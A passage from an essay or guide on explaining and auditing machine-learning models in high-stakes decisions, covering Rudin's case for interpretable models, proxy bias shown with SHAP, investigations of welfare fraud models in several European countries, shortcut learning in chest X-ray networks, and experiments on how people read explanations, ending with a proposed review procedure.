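In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining complex ones. She says this does not usually reduce accuracy when the data are tables with meaningful features. In a project on electrical failures in New York, different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data.

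Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules, and produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
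- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Simplicity also reduces mistakes in data entry. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also see at once that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that.

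Rudin also argues that explanations of complex models must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. This is a good objection to a surrogate presented as a full account of the model. It is less convincing against SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which calculate a defined quantity and can do so exactly. Rudin suggests calling many such outputs summaries of predictions instead of explanations, and the theorems above support that description.

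The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model can closely match the scores while using different inputs, so the coefficients of ProPublica's model don't show which inputs COMPAS used.

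Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer critics including Rudin. They point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people still find those reasons useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. They acknowledge other experiments in which explanations made teams perform worse, and don't regard explanations as a complete solution.

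This is a reasonable defence of using explanations as working aids, but it gives less support for using them as evidence. A heatmap can help a radiologist look in the right place without showing how the network reached its answer, and an investigator needs to know how it did. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) comes closer to meeting that need. It accepts that local explanations are incomplete and argues for using them alongside knowledge of the whole model, with stated limits and empirical checks.

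Günther and colleagues' results partly support Rudin, because explanations become informative when the model is simple enough in some known way. But a model with limited curvature can still be far too complicated to read, so explanations are useful for some models that people can't read directly. A readable model doesn't settle causal questions either. The three rules show how the prediction depends on age, but not that age causes arrests.

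Rudin proposes forbidding complex models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An auditor with the training data can make that comparison even where no law requires it, and a small gap in accuracy would undermine the argument that the complexity is necessary. But the comparison would not explain a past decision. Two models with the same error rates can disagree about individual defendants, so even understanding the three rules perfectly would not show why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

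## Looking for systematic bias across many decisions

A search for bias starts with outcomes, and attribution helps afterwards to find the inputs behind a gap. The auditor should:

1. Measure how often the model refuses or flags the members of each group, and how often it does so wrongly.
2. Compute attributions for a large sample of cases from every group, using the same method, settings and background data for all of them.
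3. Compare each feature's average attribution between the groups, keeping the signs.
4. Check which of the features that differ also predict group membership, since these are the possible proxies.
5. Change the suspect feature in the files and rerun the model, then remove the feature, retrain the model and measure the outcomes again.

### How a proxy hides behind a zero

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, apply to the toy lender. The form doesn't ask about ethnicity. High debt is equally common in both groups, but 20 people in group A have a late payment on file, compared with 60 in group B.

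| Applicant has | Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| High debt only | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Late payment only | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Both, so the lender refuses | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The lender refuses 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. Interventional SHAP still assigns ethnicity a value of zero for all 200 applicants because the formula doesn't contain it. A counterfactual test on ethnicity would also find nothing, because there is no ethnicity entry to change.

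The average SHAP values of the other features show where the gap comes from. Here the background data are all 200 applicants, so the base value is 26.

| Average SHAP value | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Late payment | −3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | 4 | 8 |

The differences add up to the 8-point gap between the groups' average scores. Late payments account for 7.6 of those points. Debt is equally common in both groups but accounts for the other 0.4, because it adds more to the score of someone who also has a late payment.

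Two common choices would have hidden this result. The usual bar chart of average absolute values would have shown 8.2 for late payments in group A and 9.4 in group B, which looks like a minor difference. If the auditor had used each group as its own background, the average total in each group would have been zero, and the gap would have disappeared.

The auditor can check whether late payments are a proxy for group by trying to predict each applicant's group from that entry alone. Guessing B for everyone with a late payment and A for everyone else is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. With many features, it is better to train a model to predict the group from all the permitted inputs, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one.

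SHAP has divided the gap in scores among the inputs, but the auditor also needs to explain the gap in refusals. If the auditor clears every late payment and reruns the formula, nobody scores above 30 and the lender refuses nobody, so the gap in refusals depends on the late-payment entry. Approving everyone is unrealistic, however, so the auditor also needs to retrain the model without late payments. If the people who pay late also live in one postcode, the new model can use the postcode to reproduce the old refusals exactly. Whether the lender may keep using late payments despite the gap is a legal question, which in the US falls under disparate-impact law.

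Refusal rates don't show how many refusals were mistakes. To measure that, the auditor needs four counts for each group: people the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained these counts for a welfare model in Amsterdam, broken down by age, gender, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood. A lender can rarely supply all four, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Welfare offices have the same problem with people they never investigate. The best remedy is for staff to check a random sample of cases, regardless of the model's score.

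### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023), working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the source code and the model file. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts. The model consists of 500 decision trees and takes 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

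Lighthouse Reports tested the model for bias without SHAP or LIME. The reporters first compared how often members of each group scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. They then ran a counterfactual test on all of the training data, about 12,700 files. They made copies of the data that differed in one trait, with everybody listed as a man in one copy and as a woman in another, and ran both through the model.

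| Trait | People as they are in the data | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents' share of the high-risk group is almost 1.7 times their share of the data | With one child, 1.09 times |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to exceed the cut-off | More than 1.5 times as likely |

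Parenthood itself therefore explains only a small part of why parents scored high. The rest comes from traits that go with it, such as having been in a relationship. Other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of the gender entry. An auditor who saw only the first column would have overestimated the direct effect of parenthood and underestimated that of gender.

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the reporters found, and about 20 inputs measured some aspect of it. Changing only one of them would have produced contradictory files and understated their combined effect. When the reporters changed the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the cut-off as people with good Dutch. They also found more than 130 rules linking inputs (for example, a parent must have at least one child) and followed them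 in the copies.

Testing one trait at a time also misses interactions, so the reporters tested whole profiles. When they gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent exceeded the cut-off, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

Unlike either technique, TreeSHAP could have divided the parents' gap among the 315 inputs. But the copies show directly how the score changes when a trait changes, and they don't depend on a choice of background data. Some of the altered people are implausible, though, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample of that size would have had about 880, even though the city's own ranking put age far ahead of every other input.

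The city withheld the labels showing whom investigators had found to have broken the rules, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare the model's error rates across groups. The results do establish that the model gave some groups higher scores and that certain traits raised the score by themselves.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had shown similar results. It had changed the selection of inputs four times without eliminating the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021. Its experience is a good reason to measure outcomes again after every retraining. The city also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

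Auditors who can read a model's formula don't need attribution methods, but they still need data on the groups it scores. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes a model that the French family benefits agency used from 2014 to 2020. The model adds up one coefficient for each of 33 variables, so the reporters could read from the code that a low income or a disability benefit raised a person's score. They could not tell how often people with those traits exceeded the cut-off, because they didn't know which traits occur together. For example, having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34, which lowers it.

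### SHAP values in the Danish investigation

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the agency that pays Danish welfare benefits, uses a model called "Really Single" to check people who receive extra child or pension payments because they live without a partner. The model is an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly to find people who look unlike most others. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines it using redacted documents covering four of the up to 60 models UDK used in 2019.

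One of the documents contained a chart of SHAP values. According to Amnesty International, inputs about housing and residence, including a "housing score" and a score for atypical residents, were among those that heavily influenced the result. UDK had blacked out how it constructs these inputs, but the housing score uses at least the size of the home and the number of rooms. Officials said in an interview that 20 adults registered in a two-room flat would be a sign of fraud.

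The chart is good evidence that the model depends on people's living arrangements, but it doesn't show their ethnicity. Amnesty International linked the two using a 2022 study of how older people in Denmark live. In that study, 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority shared a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 14 per cent of older Arab people, 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. Household size is therefore a plausible proxy for ethnic background.

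This does not mean that the model flags these groups more often. The importance of an input doesn't show which kind of household gets the higher score, and an outlier can also be someone who lives alone in a large home. To find out, the investigators needed the rate at which the model flagged each group, but UDK said it did not have the demographic data. GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of the investigation for a network of investigative journalists, adds that the agency overwrites its records of high-risk cases, so there was no history to analyse.

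Amnesty International therefore writes of a risk of discrimination by this model, which is all the evidence supports. UDK's documents describe the income input as a way to find people who earn too little to manage alone, and the SHAP chart showed that it had a noticeable effect. But the report calls the evidence that the model targets people on low incomes inconclusive.

UDK rejected the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures, and said a caseworker reviews every case before the agency acts. Its officials also said the share of real cases the models catch should be roughly the same in each demographic group. That is hard to check without demographic data and, even if true, would not show how often the models flag innocent people. In 2023, 54 per cent of the cases the agency opened with "Really Single" turned out to be legitimate, but there is no breakdown by group.

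A second model, used to find people who have moved abroad without telling the agency, takes citizenship as a direct input. UDK replied that foreign citizenship has a low weight and can by itself produce only a weak tie to another country. Even if so, citizenship could still affect the results indirectly, because the model also uses border crossings, property and bank accounts, and some of these may carry much of the same information.

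### Outcome statistics in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to release the code or inputs of a model that selected parents for checks when they claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. However, a supervisory body that had studied the model in 2018 released its data. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how the newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed the data.

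The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and record whether it found a mistake in each application. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. Precision, in the last column of the table, is the share of flagged people who had made a mistake.

| Comparison | How much more often the model selected the first group | How much more often it flagged people without mistakes | Precision |
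|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times higher without a degree |
| Income below and above the median | Nearly 3 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times higher below the median |

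The evidence of bias is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. For the other three groups the measures conflict. An innocent person with a foreign background was more likely to be investigated, but a flag on such a person was also more likely to be correct. The agency could accurately cite precision to defend the model, and its critics could accurately cite false alarms against it.

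The random sample also shows how mistakes are distributed among all applicants. Compared with that distribution, all four disadvantaged groups were still over-represented among the people the model selected. However, the data don't separate mistakes from fraud.

Lighthouse Reports also ran the data through a fairness test that the agency designed later. A group fails the first step if its share of the selected cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. Only people with a degree failed this step, because their share had halved, and they passed the second step. An auditor who is told that a model passed a fairness test should therefore ask for the threshold and the underlying rates.

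The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that selection for investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. However, Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that payments were delayed during investigations.

Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority closed the case that November on the grounds that the risks had ceased, without ruling that the model discriminated. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency said it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to resume using it, partly because it now receives absence data from employers.

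Outcome statistics were enough to bring in a regulator without access to the model. But they could not show which inputs caused the gaps, so nobody outside the agency can say whether removing an input would have helped.

### Shortcuts in X-ray models

In image models, the suspect input is usually a shortcut, and the groups to compare are often hospitals. Early in the pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

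The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative images came from the same region, also did much worse on the other collection. Simpler networks had the same problem.

In an earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

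| Training hospitals | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana University |

Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other. Ranking the combined test X-rays only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. Much of the jointly trained network's AUC of 0.931 could therefore come from recognising the hospital. An auditor who knows where each image came from can make this comparison in minutes, without an explanation method.

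DeGrave and colleagues then used Expected Gradients to look for the cues. They used negative X-rays as the references, so each heatmap showed how an image differed from them. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, or the small letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

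The researchers used the heatmaps to choose what to test, as in the doctor and nurse experiment. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran both through the network again. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones, raised its odds about 700-fold.

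These tests are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone, because they changed one cue and measured the effect against a control. They are also a reason not to rely only on tests at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well. If either is related to the diagnosis at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

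They conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of disease, but they inferred this rather than measuring it. Half of the performance disappeared in Spain, and an unknown part of the rest may also have come from shortcuts.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had a good idea of what they would find because they knew how the data had been assembled. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

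They planted a shortcut in three sets of images: hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only with one label. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other labels. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the shortcut's label, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

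They tested Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods, and measured how similar the heatmaps were using SSIM. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for Integrated Gradients and the hospital tag were:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag: its heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
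| Network ignores the tag: its heatmap and the same ideal one | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Images without a tag: heatmaps from the two networks | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not (second row). For dogs, the two rows are almost the same. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag, reruns the network and checks whether its output changes. Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM is a crude measure, so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern.

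Adebayo and colleagues take the third row as a sign that heatmaps of ordinary images would not alert anyone to the shortcut. By their own scale, though, the two networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar, so the shortcut may have affected them. An auditor usually has only one network and nothing to compare its heatmaps with. All the gradient methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

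The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants learned beforehand that there might be a shortcut. Every participant saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a user-defined concept. The table gives median answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

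| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the classifier with the shortcut. Without a warning, SmoothGrad heatmaps still lowered people's confidence in that classifier, but not enough for them to reject it. People who saw the heatmaps gave it a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4, a statistically significant difference. A 3 from someone who saw training images is weaker evidence of doubt, because that group gave every classifier a 3.

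This result is much weaker than that of the husky and wolf experiment, but in that experiment the cue was apparent from the photographs themselves. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and did not test LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. They cite research on text in which success depended on the task and the kind of shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task, so that heatmaps can be compared with other types. A good score would mean that the explanations contain traces of the shortcut, but not necessarily that a person examining a single network would notice them. The 200 participants are better evidence on whether a person would.

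An auditor should list possible shortcuts before looking at any heatmap, starting from how the images were collected. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected cue, for the label associated with that cue. If a network relies on hospital tags in X-rays, for example, heatmaps of X-rays without a tag may not show it.

Finding cues that have no location, such as blur, requires testing the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) uses networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three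 collections curated by medical professionals.

A clean result covers only the properties tested. One of the three collections, BIMCV, also supplied the positive X-rays for the Spanish data that DeGrave and colleagues used. The negative ones came from another collection, and their network learned shortcuts from the combination. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable X-ray models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. It offers free software that summarises a collection before training and suggests which images a person should check.

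## How experts and other readers use the explanations

After an analyst has computed and tested an attribution, someone has to decide what it means for the model, and readers can get this wrong even when the explanation is accurate. The most serious mistake is over-reliance, or accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Measuring over-reliance requires an experiment in which the model is sometimes wrong.

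### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 JAMA experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions each of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

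Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy.

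| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.0 points |

The researchers had expected heatmaps to restore some of the accuracy clinicians lost when using biased models, according to Veeva's listing of the trial, *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*. Heatmaps restored 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, Healthcare Dive reports. The gap in clinicians' accuracy between using accurate and biased models was 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.4 with them, so the heatmaps did little to help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

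In the university's example, the heatmap correctly showed that the biased model was responding to signs of age, so this failure differs from one in which a heatmap marks the wrong part of an X-ray. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the bright bones, realise that they indicated age and then discount the prediction. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, but these results suggest that such review is a weak safeguard.

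The clinicians were diagnosing patients, not auditing the model. An auditor could find the age rule without a heatmap by comparing the model's predictions for patients above and below 80 who had the same diagnosis. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch bias case by case, but weaker evidence about what a dedicated auditor would miss.

### Experiments that found a benefit

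*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reached a more favourable conclusion, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand the advice.

A test that uses only correct AI advice can show a gain in accuracy even when the explanation just persuades readers to defer to the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a reader makes yes-or-no diagnoses and is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and an explanation persuades the reader to give way in half of the cases where they disagree with the AI. If the AI is always right, the reader's accuracy rises by 15 points to 85 per cent. If the AI is always wrong, the reader's accuracy falls to 35 per cent. If the reader and the AI make mistakes independently, the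 explanation raises overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the heatmaps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

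Other studies in the review asked people to rate the explanations. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM got high ratings for trust and ease of understanding. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings can help a designer choose a display, but a high trust rating is not evidence that readers will reject a wrong prediction.

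### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Technical training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Five used SHAP plots and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one function per feature and can be plotted directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions.

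| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data date from 1994 and may not suit current predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| A tenth of high earners have their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns record the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
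| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Most participants noticed that the data was old, but a question had asked them directly whether the model would work on current data. Far fewer noticed the false ages, although these produced a visible spike at 38. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

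One participant compared average incomes by age, found that they matched the SHAP plot, and took this as confirmation that there was no fault. The averages and the plot matched because both came from the same altered data. SHAP was correctly showing that the model had learned the fault.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw the real plots, while others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident in the model but just as confident in the explanations, so they tended to blame the model for a fault in the plot. They were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the explanations. Across the survey, 67.5 per cent of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

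In the same survey, only 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe the score axis on a plot explaining one prediction, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Some mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. Participants had a tutorial available, so giving a reviewer the documentation does not ensure that they understand the plot.

GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did and found the task less demanding. This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read. However, the comparison involved two models and two styles of plot, so part of the difference may come from how the plots were drawn.

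People with more machine-learning experience tended to read the plots better and to be more sceptical of the model. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and scepticism strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 and −0.27. An expert's experience is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether they can read the plot in question.

Sheh suggests that readers ask themselves whether they could say what a "good" or "bad" SHAP plot would look like, and whether their opinion would change if they learned that the plot came from a different kind of model. Readers who can't describe a bad plot in advance have no clear basis for approving the one they are shown.

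### Trust in court and credit decisions

An explanation can also persuade people not to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable AI-assisted court decision. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) gives the results on seven-point scales.

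| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust, more than any other factor. The researchers see this as a way for courts to make AI-assisted decisions more legitimate. Courts owe people an explanation of how they reached a decision, and one that prevents a hopeless appeal saves the litigant time and money.

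But the release describes no comparison between correct and mistaken decisions, so the results can't show which kind of decision people became less likely to appeal. If explanations reduce appeals equally for both, some wrong decisions will stand that would otherwise have been overturned. The participants were also imagining a case, and people with their liberty or savings at stake may behave differently. An agency should not treat a fall in appeals after it introduces explanations as evidence that its decisions have improved.

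In an online experiment for *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tested whether explanations help consumers find mistakes in credit decisions. The decisions could be wrong because of incorrect data or flawed logic. According to a trade body's summary, AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data that the algorithm used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. A lender that tested its explanations on only one kind of error could therefore choose a format that makes the other kind harder to spot.

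### A review procedure

There is little direct evidence about how auditors, loan officers and judges use these explanations, so anyone writing a procedure for them has to rely on research on other readers. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is reasonable but untested.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Check that each reviewer can read the plot | Reasonable: many data scientists could not, but this does not show that a check improves reviews |
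| Write down the expected reasons before seeing the attribution | Partly tested: related techniques reduced over-reliance on AI advice |
| Include cases with planted faults | Tested as a way to measure readers, only reasonable as a way to make them more careful |
| Use two reviewers who work separately | Reasonable |
| Record what the explanation changed | Tested as a way to measure influence, only reasonable as a safeguard |

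The person running the audit can check that reviewers understand the plot by asking each of them to explain a sample plot in their own words. For the toy lender, a reviewer should be able to say that a SHAP value of 30 for debt is debt's share of the gap between this applicant's score and the reference score. A reviewer who calls it the probability of default needs more training before starting.

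Next, reviewers read the applicant's file and the model's score and write down which features they expect to matter, in which direction, and what would surprise them. This resembles cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements, for example by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reports that such techniques can reduce over-reliance, though it studied people making decisions with AI advice, which is a different task from auditing a model. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study similarly said that it was hard to evaluate the tool's output without starting from a hypothesis.

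An attribution that contradicts the written expectations may still be correct, so the reviewer should run a counterfactual test before rejecting it.

Planted faults should cover the different things that can go wrong. Jabbour and colleagues planted them in the model, and Kaur and colleagues planted them in the data and in the plots. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes planting them in an explanation. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, had experts remove any combination that could be a rare but real case, and showed the results to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling. In a lending audit, the planted fault could be a late payment copied from another person's file.

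Reviewers in an audit can know that some faulty cases have been planted, as long as they don't know which. The audit needs more than one or two planted cases, because a reviewer who catches only half of all faults has a 25 per cent chance of catching both of two, but only a 3 per cent chance of catching all of five. Someone other than the reviewers should keep the list of planted cases and remove those cases before calculating the audit's results.

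A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 40 per cent of faults, both will miss 16 per cent, but that figure stays at 40 per cent if they misread the plot in the same way. It is therefore sensible to pair someone who knows the explanation method with someone who knows lending, and to keep their notes separate until both have finished. Researchers have compared groups with individuals in AI-assisted predictions of reoffending, but people who discuss a case together are not independent reviewers.

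The last step is to record each judgement before and after the reviewer sees the attribution. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses a similar design, in which participants judge a loan application on their own and may change their answer after seeing the AI's advice and an explanation. Because the advice and the explanation appear together, that design can't separate their effects. Auditors can avoid this by showing the model's output from the start and holding back only the attribution. They should also ask reviewers to reconsider some cases without seeing the attribution, since a second look can change a judgement by itself.

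Suppose a reviewer judges 20 files, ten of which contain planted faults:

| | Before the attribution | After the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files flagged | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound files flagged | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct judgements | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The attribution helped this reviewer find two more faults but also led to three more false alarms. Reporting only the first row would make this look like an improvement. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a file that has no fault, compared with how much harm it does to miss a faulty one. With only 20 files, the difference could also be due to chance.

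An organisation that reviews many decisions can run a larger test, based on the loan-approval study in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). The study assigns each participant to one condition, such as no AI, predictions alone, Shapley values or counterfactuals, and includes correct and wrong advice at high and low AI confidence. Confident wrong advice is the most important case to include, because it gives reviewers the least warning of an error.

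## Documenting a model and giving reasons to the people affected

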